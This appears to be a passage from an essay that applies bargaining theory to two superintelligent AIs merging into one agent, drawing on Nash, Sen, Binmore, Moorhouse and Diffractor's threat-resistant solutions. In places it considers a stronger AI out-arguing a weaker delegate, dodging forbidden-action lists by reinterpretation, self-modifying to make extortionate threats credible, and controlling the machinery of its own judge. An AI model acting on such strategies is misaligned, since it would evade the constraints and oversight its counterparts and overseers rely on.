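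Haggling also uses up resources. If it consumed a tenth of the vetoed part, each side would get 0.45 of that part, and the largest veto A would accept would fall from 0.45 to 0.40. B would then get 0.24. Buchanan and Tullock expect rational bargainers to reach an efficient agreement eventually, because the gains remain available after a failed round and each side has learned something about the other. They allow that the bargaining may use up more than the agreement is worth. Delay is worse if the resources decay or an outside enemy is approaching. Their apple and coconut example, in which each small trade leaves less to fight over, suggests a partial remedy. The merged agent could divide the vetoed part into many parcels and seek consent for each, so that one deadlock would idle only one parcel.

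A loses more from vetoes when there are more parties. Suppose A faces nine small rivals that are together as strong as B, and each of the ten parties has a veto. The Nash solution gives each a tenth of the vetoed part, so A gets 0.9 − 0.8v and accepts a veto over at most 0.225 of the resources, half the earlier limit. Here B would be the one to gain by splitting into copies before the talks.

A party can also use a veto to demand concessions for allowing something it doesn't mind. If the merged agent plans to build a telescope on a moon that B has no interest in, but B's veto covers the moon, B's side can ask for half of what the telescope is worth to A in return for its consent. The terms could limit the veto to actions that damage B's goals, but then somebody would have to judge which ones do.

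### Sen's liberal paradox

B might ask for a veto only over its own affairs. Even a veto this narrow can conflict with Pareto efficiency, as the economist Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). Sen considered rules that turn individuals' rankings of outcomes into one ranking for society. Tarrant (2004), in *Did John Stuart Mill Reconcile Commitment to Liberty*, sets out Sen's three conditions. The rule must work for any set of individual preferences. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, society must rank the preferred outcome higher. At least two people must each have the final say over at least one pair of outcomes. Sen showed that no rule can meet all three conditions.

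In the standard example, which Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) retells, two people called Lewd and Prude have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd would most like Prude to have to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and least wants it to go unread. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Each man may decide whether he himself reads the book. Prude prefers nobody reading it to reading it himself, so society must rank "nobody reads" above "Prude reads". Lewd prefers reading it to nobody reading it, so society must rank "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads". "Lewd reads" therefore ranks first, although both men would rather Prude read the book.

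A merged agent could face the same problem. Suppose it can build a dangerous laboratory in the region reserved for A's goals, in the region reserved for B's, or nowhere. A's side most prefers the laboratory in B's region, where an accident would spare A's projects, and least prefers no laboratory. B's side most prefers no laboratory, but would rather have one in its own region, under its own safeguards, than in A's. If each side has the final say over its own region, B's side blocks the laboratory there and the merged agent builds it in A's region, even though both sides would have preferred it in B's.

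The obvious solution is for B's side to give up its veto in exchange for A's side agreeing not to have a laboratory at home. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) points out that such a deal is a contract enforced by the state. If Lewd later reads the book anyway, the state will order him to pay a penalty and, if he refuses, imprison him. A merged agent may not need a state to enforce the trade, because it can carry out both halves itself. But the terms of the merger must allow each side to waive its veto.

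An Econlib critic of Sen replies that the conflict comes from nosey preferences, which are about what other people do in their own sphere. This may be a good reason to disregard Lewd's wish to see Prude read. The reply is less useful for A and B, because A wants as many paperclips as possible and so cares about all metal, including the metal in B's region. The parties could remove the conflict by designing the merged agent to ignore A's preferences about B's region, but A would expect compensation for giving up something it values.

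### Who holds the veto once the parties are gone

Buchanan and Tullock note that dictatorship is the way to make decisions with the least effort, but that nobody who might come to disagree with a dictator would rationally hand over important ones. In a value handshake, A and B hand over all their decisions to the merged agent. Defenders of the handshake can answer that A and B choose the merged agent's objective themselves, and Buchanan and Tullock grant that delegation may look rational if the common good is easy to identify and the ruler will stay benevolent. A veto protects B if the merged agent turns out differently than intended, but something else must exercise it because B no longer exists after the merger.

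B could leave behind a delegate, a small separate AI that shares B's goals and only approves or blocks the merged agent's plans. The delegate could respond to dangers that nobody foresaw when the parties signed. A commenter on finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a forum post about agreements made before very powerful AI arrives, suggests settling only general principles and trusting "the smarter and wiser actors of the future" to interpret them fairly. B's delegate could take part in that interpretation.

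The merged agent would probably be far more capable than the delegate, so it could talk the delegate out of a veto, win its consent with small concessions, or propose plans too complicated for it to understand. The delegate also needs some physical means of stopping the merged agent, such as control over the machinery that works the vetoed resources, or the merged agent can ignore it. But a delegate that can shut down nearly half of all resources is a rival power, and A agreed to merge to get rid of a rival.

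B's representative could instead be part of the merged agent. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop a model for this, though they designed it for a person unsure which moral theory is right. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true. The delegates bargain and trade votes before voting. Newberry and Ord favour "proportional chances voting", in which an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning.

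Suppose that in a merger A has 90 delegates and B has 10. A's delegates would win every vote under majority rule, but proportional chances voting gives B's delegates a 10% chance of winning, which they can use to bargain. Suppose A's favourite plan is worth 1 to A and 0 to B, B's favourite is worth the reverse, and a compromise is worth 0.95 to A and 0.50 to B. If each side votes for its favourite, A expects 0.90 and B expects 0.10, so both prefer the compromise. If A and B simply want the same resource, no such compromise exists, and the lottery gives them the same expected shares as a 90-10 handshake.

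This leverage falls short of a veto. In one of Newberry and Ord's examples, a parliament of 100 delegates chooses a dinner. Twenty delegates hold that eating pork is always wrong, while forty represent a theory that favours the pork pie. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on lentil curry, which none of them strongly opposes. But if the talks broke down and the forty voted for the pie, it would still have a 40% chance of winning. B would be in a worse position, because if A's delegates insisted on an action that B considered intolerable, B's delegates would have only a one in ten chance of stopping it. If the question came up twice, their chance of stopping it both times would be one in a hundred.

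Newberry and Ord dislike the chance that the lottery will select an option almost nobody supports, so they have the delegates bargain in the belief that a lottery will decide, then give victory to the option with the most votes. They admit that members of a real parliament would see through this, but the theory can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't. Sub-agents of a superintelligence would presumably notice, and A's ninety delegates would then stop making concessions. The merged agent would have to hold a real lottery that neither side could rig. It would also need a rule against voting to abolish the lottery, or A's delegates could propose abolishing it and win nine times out of ten.

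The parliament's choices can also be inconsistent. If three parties have equal numbers of delegates, two thirds of the delegates may prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. And if the delegates decide issues one at a time, they can end up with a series of choices that all of them like less than another available series. Settling everything in a single vote would prevent this, but Newberry and Ord consider such a vote intractably complex. A merged agent that noticed it was making choices all its delegates liked less would have some reason to replace its parliament with a single objective.

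Another comment on finm's post proposes that the United States and China build one superintelligence together and give each country a share of influence in its moral parliament. The commenter thinks this also solves the problem of enforcement. It may, for trades between the delegates, because one agent carries out both sides of each trade. But enforcing the parliament's own rules still depends on the agent that contains it. B could ask for something simpler, its own share of the resources. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant examine a similar arrangement in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, where a donor splits a budget among charities in proportion to how much he believes the moral theories that recommend them. If B's delegates controlled a tenth of the resources, they could protect whatever lay within that tenth without having to win a draw.

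A fixed list of forbidden actions needs no representative. If B's goal is to keep one ecosystem alive, the terms can forbid the merged agent to damage it. Nobody can hold out for payment or sell the protection under pressure, because nobody has the power to waive it. For the same reason, nobody can grant an exception when both sides would gain from one, as with the laboratory. The list also does little for an AI that wants thumbtacks, since forbidding the merged agent to touch some metal doesn't produce any thumbtacks.

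The merged agent can still get around the list, for example by deciding that moving the ecosystem to a colder planet does not count as damage, or by causing the damage in a way the list leaves out. So B needs definitions precise enough for both sides to check while they build the merged agent, and a merged agent that copies the list faithfully whenever it redesigns itself. The list does let A calculate how much it would give up before it signs. If the ecosystem takes up a fraction q of the resources and the merged agent divides the rest 90-10, A gets 0.9(1 − q) and will accept the ban as long as q is at most 0.20. If B wants only the ecosystem, A gets all the rest and will accept a ban covering up to 0.28 of the resources.

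## Agreeing before anyone knows who will be stronger

B has to negotiate a floor or a veto with a rival that already knows it is stronger. But behind a veil of uncertainty, neither AI knows yet which will become A. If each is equally likely to end up in either position, a future war is worth 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.40 to each, and a peaceful division of the whole unit is worth 0.50.

Each AI's expected share is 0.50 under both an equal split and a 90-10 handshake, because an even chance of 0.90 or 0.10 averages 0.50. An AI with linear utility therefore has a reason to rule out war in advance, but no reason to protect whichever side turns out weaker. An AI with diminishing returns does have a reason to protect the weaker side. If its utility is the square root of its share, it values an even chance of 0.90 or 0.10 only as much as a certain 0.40, so it would prefer an equal split, which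 guarantees it 0.50. Agreeing behind a veil of uncertainty to protect the weaker side is a form of mutual insurance, which appeals only to parties who dislike risk.

### Harsanyi's average and Rawls's guarantee

The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both used a thicker veil, now usually called the veil of ignorance. As the philosopher Samir Okasha describes it, Rawls imagined a rational person choosing between social arrangements without knowing which member of society she would become. Harsanyi had given a similar task to a "sympathetic, impartial observer" in papers from 1953 and 1955.

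In *The Origins of Fair Play*, the economist Ken Binmore (2007) explains how the two veils differ. Two foragers, Adam and Eve, agree to share food on days when only one of them finds any. Neither knows who will be unlucky tomorrow, so each is insuring a possible future self. Behind the veil of ignorance, Adam would instead have to pretend that he might turn out to be Eve. Two AIs that know their own goals but not their future strength are in the foragers' position.

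Harsanyi assumes that the chooser thinks she is equally likely to become anyone, and that she maximises her expected utility. Her expected utility is then the average of everyone's utilities, so she picks the arrangement with the highest average. Rawls argued that she would instead use the maximin rule and pick the arrangement whose worst-off member does best.

The two answers differ in a small game from Binmore's book *Natural Justice* (2005). Adam and Eve must pick one of ten places to meet, and if they fail to agree, Adam gets 4 units of utility and Eve gets 2. The table shows what each would gain over those amounts at three of the places, assuming a unit counts the same whoever receives it.

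| Place | Adam's gain | Eve's gain | Average gain | Smaller gain | Product of gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 576 |
| 7 | 30 | 20 | 25 | 20 | 600 |
| 8 | 36 | 16 | 26 | 16 | 576 |

Harsanyi's chooser picks place 8 and Rawls's picks place 6. Adam and Eve would reach place 7, the Nash solution, if they bargained face to face with equal skill and no veil of ignorance.

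Both choosers need a rate of exchange between Adam's utility and Eve's. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Egalitarian and Utilitarian Social Contracts* (2010) works out what happens if one of Eve's units is worth two of Adam's. The highest weighted sum is then at place 3, which suits Eve, but equal gains now require Adam to get two units for each of hers. The pair would have to alternate between places 7 and 8, and Adam would gain about 34 units to Eve's 17. Two AIs that want different things have no agreed rate of this kind, though if both want the same resource, they can agree to compare shares of it instead.

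### Binmore's argument about enforcement

Binmore thinks Rawls reached roughly the right answer for the wrong reason, and argues this at length in *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (two volumes, 1994 and 1998) and *Natural Justice*. Like Harsanyi, he holds that a rational chooser maximises expected utility, so he rejects Rawls's use of maximin. But Harsanyi and Rawls both assume that people will keep to whatever they would have agreed behind the veil, Harsanyi because of "moral commitment" and Rawls because of a "natural duty" to comply with just institutions. In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, Binmore (2006) calls this assumption wishful thinking.

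Binmore makes the same complaint in earlier papers. In *Social Contract I* (1989), he lists three difficulties with Harsanyi's model, one of which is that it gives no reason for commitment. In *Social Contract II* (1988), he points out that making a commitment, unlike announcing one, requires some mechanism to enforce it.

With an outside enforcer, Adam and Eve can agree on place 8, where each expects to gain 26. Whoever turns out to be Eve gains only 16, but the enforcer holds her to the deal. Without an enforcer, she can refuse and ask for the roles to be drawn again, because she would expect to gain 26 from a new draw. The economist Robert Sugden, in a comment printed with Binmore's lecture, describes this as a right to demand a re-run of the whole exercise. A deal survives only if neither party would gain from another draw, so their gains must be equal. That leaves place 6, where each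 gains 24. Removing the enforcer therefore changes the result from utilitarian to egalitarian and lowers each party's expected gain by 2.

This reasoning doesn't protect B, even though two superintelligences have no enforcer above them. Eve can ask for another draw only because the first one was imaginary. Adam was always Adam, and the two of them can easily pretend again. A race for strength really happens, and once A has won it, A can refuse to run it again.

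For Binmore, Eve's demand has force because she and Adam expect to deal with each other again. He relies on the folk theorem, a result about games that the same players repeat indefinitely. If the players are patient and can watch one another, they can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it, because anyone who cheats loses the benefits of future cooperation. A value handshake ends the repetition and so removes this pressure on A, just as it removes the danger behind Moehler's guarantee.

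The egalitarian solution also equalises gains over the status quo, so the result depends on when the AIs bargain. Before either is stronger, each expects 0.40 from war, and equal gains bring both to 0.50. Once A is ahead, A expects 0.72 from war and B expects 0.08, so equal gains give A 0.82 and B 0.18, the same split the Nash solution gave without a veil. This fits Binmore's view that fairness evolved to balance power, never to substitute for it.

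Even those figures assume that A's gains and B's gains count equally. Binmore's formula makes each party's gain proportional to a "social index", a number that a culture attaches to a person in a given setting. If A's index were nine times B's, A would gain 0.18 and B 0.02, which is the 90-10 handshake. Binmore expects social evolution to adjust the indices until the fair outcome coincides with the Nash solution. In the meeting game, indices of 3 for Adam and 2 for Eve would do this by moving the fair choice from place 6 to place 7. Ślepowroński notes in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore* that the theory allows very unequal outcomes, and argues that it fails to justify egalitarian policies even if it is true.

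Binmore uses the theory to explain how human fairness evolved, beginning with food-sharing in families. Sugden doubts it even for people. He says drivers at a crossroads give way to whoever arrived first because they have learned to expect it from each other, not because they have worked out a bargain behind a veil. Two AIs built in different galaxies would share neither the evolution Binmore describes nor the habits Sugden describes. Only a narrower claim applies to them, which is that the lucky party needs a reason to keep a deal made behind a veil.

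### A deal between the United States and China

Fin Moorhouse's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives a worked example of a real veil of uncertainty. Moorhouse considers agreements that the United States and China might make before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI, published the paper, and finm's forum post summarising it prompted the proposal for a joint superintelligence.

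Each country now holds 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to control nearly everything. The winner will hold 10,000 units and the loser 1. Moorhouse assumes that both countries care about the order of magnitude of what they hold, so each one's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources. Winning is then worth 4 and losing 0.

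At even odds, the gamble has an expected utility of 2, the same as getting 100 units for sure. An even split would guarantee each country 5,000, fifty times as much. Each would accept any share above 1% of the total, so almost any split would be acceptable to both.

The room for agreement shrinks slowly as the odds become more lopsided. If the United States has a chance p of winning, its gamble has a utility of 4p. An even split gives it 5,000 units, which have a utility of about 3.7, so it prefers the split as long as p is no more than about 0.92. The same reasoning applies to China, whose chance of winning is 1 − p, so both prefer an even split while p is between about 0.08 and 0.92. At p = 0.99, some deal is still better than the gamble for both, but the United States would demand at least 91% of the resources.

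Moorhouse measures the benefit of a deal by its surplus, which is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side receives the guaranteed amount it values as much as its gamble.

| Chance that the United States wins | Surplus from a deal | Share of all resources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 9,800 | 98.0% |
| 0.90 | 6,016 | 60.2% |
| 0.95 | 3,688 | 36.9% |
| 0.99 | 879 | 8.8% |

He also proves that the surplus can be expected to shrink from any starting point. The expected future value of a rational estimate of p equals its present value, but the surplus falls more when p moves away from 0.5 than it rises when p moves the same distance toward 0.5. Suppose p is 0.90 and news will move it to either 0.99 or 0.81, with equal probability. The surplus would become 879 or about 8,256, an average of 4,568, compared with 6,016 today.

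The United States, as the favourite, may still want to wait. If the two sides always split the surplus equally, it would get about 6,989 units today and an average of 7,713 after the news. Moorhouse answers that China can secure an early deal by accepting less than half the surplus. In this example, an immediate split of 8,000 units for the United States and 2,000 for China is better for both than waiting, because it spares them the risk.

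All of this depends heavily on the logarithm. The next table repeats the calculation for countries that mind risk less.

| Utility of resources | Certain amount worth as much as an even gamble | Highest chance of winning at which a side accepts an even split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithm | 100 | 0.92 |
| Square root | 2,550 | 0.70 |
| Linear | 5,000.5 | just under 0.50 |

With linear utility, there are no odds at which both sides accept an even split. Even at p = 0.5, each slightly prefers the gamble, because the loser keeps one unit in addition to the winner's 10,000. With logarithmic utility, the result is also sensitive to how much the loser keeps. If the loser kept 100 units instead of 1, an even gamble would be worth as much as a guaranteed 1,000 units, ten times more than before.

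Moorhouse's figures leave out the damage a conflict would cause, and that damage would give even risk-neutral parties a reason to make a deal. If fighting reduced the winner's prize to 8,000 units, they would accept an even split as long as their chance of winning was no higher than about 0.625, as in the running example. So the veil adds nothing for two AIs that want as many paperclips and thumbtacks as possible. Governments answerable to people who fear ruin have a much better reason to insure each other.

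### Guardrails without a judge

The same ignorance that makes an early deal attractive also makes it easier to get wrong. Moorhouse worries that people will sign away enormous resources before they understand what those resources are worth. He recalls that in the 1990s Russia gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, and most sold theirs almost at once for trivial sums. He suggests several guardrails, mainly for deals between individuals.

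One is a test that only parties who understand the stakes could pass. Another is a cap on how much anyone can pledge, perhaps 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. In the model of the United States and China, a deal with this cap keeps most of its benefit. If each country pledged a tenth of whatever it ended up with, the winner would keep about 9,000 units and the loser would have about 1,001. With logarithmic utility, an even chance of those two outcomes is worth as much as a guaranteed 3,000 units, up from 100 with no deal. A small transfer helps this much because the first thousand units matter so much to the loser.

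Moorhouse also proposes ways to void deals that were clearly mistaken when the parties made them, going further than the doctrines of duress and unconscionability that courts now apply. The parties could, for example, agree that a particular future AI model will decide whether their deal was ill-conceived. He acknowledges the questions of who adjudicates, by what standard, and how they would tell a real mistake from ordinary regret. Regret alone doesn't show that a deal was a mistake, since every insurance contract has a party who later wishes it hadn't signed. Unlike a cap, which nobody needs to interpret, this safeguard depends on a judge. A country that has just won 10,000 units and owes half of them would have a strong incentive to argue that the deal was a mistake, and by then it might control the computers that the judge runs on.

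Two replies to Moorhouse's post would change the deal. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests that the parties settle only general principles. If they trust some later process to rescue them from bad terms, he asks, why not leave most of the terms to it? He suspects that wise deals would look quite different from any that Moorhouse describes. His proposal would keep the parties from fixing terms while they know too little, but it would also postpone the hard bargaining to a time when one side may be much stronger. That side could then interpret a principle of fair exchange in its own favor, which would be harder to detect than breaking a precise promise of half the resources.

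Oscar D, the commenter who proposed the joint superintelligence, fears that two separate powers would keep threatening each other and waste resources racing to settle space. In his preferred version, the two countries agree on a few moral precepts or a process of moral reflection, train the AI on both Western and Chinese texts, and let it act as it sees fit. Each government presumably believes that honest reflection would vindicate its own system, so each expects to do well. This makes the surplus larger than in Moorhouse's model, where both sides agree on the odds. As with Critch's bets, one of the two is probably wrong, but the loser would find out only after both had handed over power. That makes this deal harder to abandon than a promise to share.

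### When the odds are already known

The two AIs in Scott Alexander's story both know that the odds are 60-40, so they know who is stronger but not who would win. Moorhouse's example suggests that they might still agree on an even split, since a sufficiently cautious favourite would accept one even with a 0.90 chance of winning. A linear AI would not accept an even split at those odds. In the standing example, A will not leave B more than 0.28 once it knows that its own chance is 0.9.

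Alexander's AIs also had no earlier chance to make a deal. Neither knew the other existed until they met, and by the time they could talk, they could measure each other's strength. The United States and China can negotiate before the race is decided, but two AIs from different galaxies can only ask what they would have agreed to if they had met sooner.

Even a deal the parties actually made may not last. Suppose two linear AIs at even odds promise each other 0.50, and one of them then becomes A. It would get 0.50 by keeping the promise and 0.72 by going to war, so it will break the promise or threaten to. Moorhouse suggests remedies for this, from keeping the two powers' growth in balance to building AI systems that enforce the treaty. If no such remedy is available, the parties should discount the promise from the start.

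They could still use the veil to choose among the promises A would keep. Suppose again that utility is the square root of the share. In war, A has a 0.9 chance of holding 0.8 of the unit, which is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 0.648. It would therefore honour a promise that left B up to 0.352. Behind the veil, an even chance of 0.648 or 0.352 is worth as much as a guaranteed 0.489, compared with 0.50 for an enforceable equal split and 0.40 for the 90-10 handshake. The parties could therefore get most of the insurance they want without an enforcer.

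This is close to Binmore's idea of fairness as a way of selecting one stable outcome from many, and it has the same weakness. Leaving B with 0.10 is also stable, and A much prefers it, so the earlier agreement helps B only if both sides expect it to determine which outcome they choose.

### Updateless decision theory

Some decision theorists think an AI could have a reason to keep such an agreement, or even one it never made. Wei Dai, who made the early argument for merging AIs, proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. An ordinary rational agent updates its beliefs on what it observes, then takes whichever action looks best. An updateless agent works out which policy would have looked best before it observed anything, where a policy specifies an action for every situation it might meet. It then follows that policy, even if another action would now serve it better.

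The standard illustration is counterfactual mugging, a puzzle Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009. A being that reliably predicts people's choices tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the being asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the being gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and an agent that reasons from what it now knows keeps its money. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays.

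A strong AI could reason about a weak one in the same way. It might easily have been the weaker party, and it would then have wanted the stronger one to share. If its utility is the square root of its share, then from behind the veil a policy of splitting equally is as good as a guaranteed share of 0.50, and a policy of taking 0.90 is as good as a guaranteed share of 0.40. It therefore shares, although it already knows that it is A and has promised B nothing.

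This reasoning works only if the strong AI's generosity affects how it would have fared if it had been weak, just as the being in the puzzle rewards only people who would have paid. If its rival would have taken 0.90 regardless, sharing lowers the AI's payoff when it is strong without raising it when it is weak. Each AI therefore has to predict the other's policy well, or read it from the other's code. For an AI with linear utility, both policies are worth 0.50, so updateless reasoning doesn't favor sharing.

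Critics of the theory see no point in giving up real resources for the sake of a situation that the agent knows did not occur. Defenders reply that an agent which foresaw such situations would choose to become updateless. That is a good reason to adopt the policy in advance, but it has little force for an AI that was built to update and already knows it is strong. If such an AI makes itself updateless now, the commitment will cover only what it has yet to learn. So B can't assume that A is updateless just because A is intelligent.

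Even if both AIs are updateless, they must still settle which earlier state of ignorance should bind them, an objection Issawiki raised to Alexander's version of the idea. It could be the moment before they detected each other, or the moment each began to run. Those moments may not be early enough, because an AI might already have known enough physics to work out its prospects and just not have done the calculation. Going back to before its builders chose its goal would replace the veil of uncertainty with something like Harsanyi's veil of ignorance. The paperclip AI would then have to give weight to thumbtacks, which its present goal gives it no reason to do.

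In Moorhouse's figures, the least a party will accept depends heavily on the moment it reasons from. A party that reasons from even odds will accept anything over 100 of the 10,000 units. If it reasons from a later moment, when its chance had risen to 0.90, it will hold out for 3,981, and at 0.99 for about 9,120. A will favour a late starting point and B an early one, and their relative strength may also decide which they use.

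## Excluding extortion from the bargain

Floors, vetoes and veils don't change B's alternative to a deal, which is a war it will probably lose. B could get better terms by making that war worse for A. Suppose B can reduce what A expects to have after a war from 0.72 to 0.42, while B's own expectation stays at 0.08. Peace then saves 0.50 instead of 0.20, and splitting that saving equally gives A 0.67 and B 0.33. B would have got 0.18 without the threat, so it gains 0.15 without having to carry the threat out.

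### Threats as moves in the bargain

Nash's 1950 solution takes the no-deal point as given. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends the theory to players who can choose what will happen if they fail to agree. Each player first picks a threat, and the two threats together fix the no-deal point from which they bargain. Since both can foresee how the bargain will go, each picks the threat that most improves its own final share.

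The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten later called the two situations bargaining with fixed threats and with variable threats, and *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) uses the same terms. Threats are fixed if the situation determines what each side gets without a deal, and variable if each side can choose among several ways to retaliate and commit to one. B's weapon turns a bargain with fixed threats into one with variable threats.

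When both sides value the resource linearly and can divide it freely, an equal split of the savings gives

B's share = ½ + ½ × (B's no-deal payoff − A's no-deal payoff).

B's share depends only on the difference between the two no-deal payoffs, so a threat that would lower A's no-deal payoff by h and B's by c raises B's share by half of h − c. B can therefore gain from a threat that would hurt B too, if it would hurt A more. If B could destroy half the resources in a war instead of a fifth, A's no-deal payoff would fall by 0.27 and B's by 0.03, so B's share would rise by 0.12, from 0.18 to 0.30.

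A may not believe such a threat, since B would have no reason to carry it out once talks had failed. Nash's model avoids this problem by assuming the players are committed to their threats. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) finds that enforcement is much less of a problem when the players meet repeatedly and can sign contracts. Two AIs about to merge have neither repeated meetings nor contracts, so B would need some way to bind itself, perhaps by rewriting its own code.

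### The CoCo value

The cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, condenses this theory into a formula for two players who can pay each other. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) explains it with two hot-dog vendors. Each vendor chooses every day between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. If vendor 2 went to the airport instead, they would earn $600 and $80, which is $280 more in total.

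The formula splits the game into two simpler ones. In the cooperative game, each vendor receives half of their combined profit, which is at most $340 each. In the competitive game, vendor 1 wins half the difference between their profits and vendor 2 loses the same amount. Both choose the beach in this game, and half the difference is $100. Adding the results of the two games gives vendor 1 $440 and vendor 2 $240, so vendor 1 takes the beach and pays vendor 2 $160.

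The competitive game is harmless here because both vendors would go to the beach even without an agreement. In the standing example, the competitive game is a war in which B uses its weapon. Half the difference between 0.42 and 0.08 is 0.17, so A gets 0.50 + 0.17 = 0.67, as before. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, extend this kind of value to any number of players, who can all threaten one another.

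Kalai and Kalai show that the CoCo value is the only one that satisfies five axioms:

- The players' values add up to the largest total they can achieve.
- A player whose payoff is higher than the other's in every outcome also gets the higher value.
- Adding a constant to a player's payoffs adds the same constant to that player's value.
- A new strategy that only mixes existing ones changes nothing.
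- Gaining a new strategy never lowers a player's value.

The last axiom lets players gain by making threats. Kalai and Kalai defend it by arguing that an arbitrator should reward players for revealing their options, or at least not punish them, because knowing the options helps the arbitrator find the best joint plan. That is reasonable for an option such as moving to the airport, but B's weapon does not improve any joint plan.

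In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* (2022), the pseudonymous LessWrong author Diffractor objects that the CoCo value encourages players to acquire threats. In Diffractor's example, your opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid a harm that you don't care about. Under the CoCo value, merely acquiring the ability to inflict it earns you $500. Suppose that two equally strong AIs can each spend 0.10 on a weapon that would reduce the other's payoff in a war by 0.3. Buying it raises an AI's share by 0.15 whatever the other does, so both buy. The threats cancel out and each AI ends up with 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40, which is what it would have expected from a war without the weapons.

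Diffractor's first remedy was to count only fallback plans that both sides would actually want to follow if talks failed. This excludes burning half the resources, which would leave B 0.03 worse off. But it still allows the free weapon, because B would gain nothing by sparing A. Many pairs of plans usually pass the test, and Diffractor had no principled way to choose among them. A commenter added that parties could gain by changing their preferences before the talks. B could rewrite itself to enjoy destroying A's resources, and it would then want to carry out its threat.

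### The ROSE value

In September 2022, Diffractor proposed a replacement called the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". It has to pass a test called threat resistance. The bargain must stay exactly the same if every player is given buttons that destroy utility, up to some limit, and that a player can press without penalty alongside any other move. Otherwise, players would have a reason to build such buttons.

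Diffractor starts with a one-sided case in which Bob chooses an action and Alice can only pay him. Here is an example with three actions.

| Bob's action | Alice gets | Bob gets | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bob's favourite | 10 | 41 | 51 |
| Best for the pair | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Spiteful | −65 | 35 | −30 |

Under the CoCo value, Bob threatens the spiteful action. Moving from there to the best action for the pair gains 110, which they split equally, so Alice ends up with −10 and Bob with 90. Under the ROSE value, Alice pays Bob 11 to choose the best action for the pair. He gets 41, as much as his favourite action would have given him, and she keeps 39. (Diffractor has her add a cent so that Bob is not indifferent.)

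This result follows from five axioms: each player gets at least its security level, the total is as large as possible, duplicate actions make no difference, extra actions never hurt Bob, and the outcome is threat-resistant. The proof builds a game whose solution is obvious and then turns it into the original game.

1. Give Bob only the best action for the pair and a new button that pays Alice 39 and Bob 41. Bob can guarantee himself 41 by pressing it. Alice is sure of 39, because neither option gives her less and she can refuse to pay. These guarantees add up to 80, the largest possible total, so the payoffs must be 39 and 41.
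2. Let Bob destroy any amount of his own or Alice's utility for free. By threat resistance, the payoffs stay the same.
3. Restore Bob's favourite and spiteful actions. He could already produce the same results by pressing the button and then destroying 29 of Alice's utility, or 104 of hers and 6 of his own. These actions are therefore duplicates and change nothing.
4. Take away the button and the power to destroy. Losing options can't help Bob, so he gets at most 41, and his favourite action still guarantees him 41. The total is still 80, so Alice still gets 39. This is the original game.

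Diffractor rejects the obvious alternative of assuming that Bob takes his favourite action if talks fail and then splitting the gains equally. Under that rule, a tiny change in Bob's tastes could give him a different favourite and make Alice's payoff jump. The ROSE value avoids the jump by giving Alice the whole gain, which can be hard on Bob. One reader pointed out that a baker who would otherwise throw away a finished loaf gets only a cent for it. To get more, he would have to agree on a price before baking.

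When both players can act, the ROSE value imagines a fair draw for who moves first. The first mover commits to an action and pays the other just enough to choose the reply that is best for the pair. The second mover can then promise the first that same payoff in return for following the best joint plan, and keep whatever is left. In symbols, the most A could extract by moving first is

S_A = max over A's actions of [max over B's replies of (U_A + U_B) − max over B's replies of U_B],

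where U_A and U_B are the players' payoffs. S_B is the same with the roles reversed. If M is the largest total they can achieve, then

A's ROSE value = ½M + ½(S_A − S_B), and B's ROSE value = ½M + ½(S_B − S_A).

This has the same form as the CoCo value, but its competitive part compares how much each side could extract instead of how far each could outdo the other.

In the running example, suppose each AI names a division, and they go to war if the divisions differ. If A moves first, it can demand 0.92, since B can get only 0.08 by fighting. If B moves first, it can demand 0.28. A's ROSE value is therefore ½ + ½(0.92 − 0.28) = 0.82, and B's is 0.18. The next table shows how B's share changes when B can also harm A.

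| What B can do for free | B's share, CoCo | B's share, ROSE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Press a button that costs A 0.3, whatever A does | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Cost A 0.3 only if A refuses B's division | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Torment A without limit if A refuses B's division | 1.00 | 0.54 |

The ROSE value works as intended against an unconditional button, because pressing it hurts A just as much if A agrees as if A fights, so it gives A no reason to agree. But an extortionist would want to make the harm conditional on refusal, and then B gets the full 0.33. Diffractor concedes that conditional threats still benefit the threatener. The gain is proportional to what the threatener can take, not to how horrible the threat is, which is why unlimited torment brings B only 0.54.

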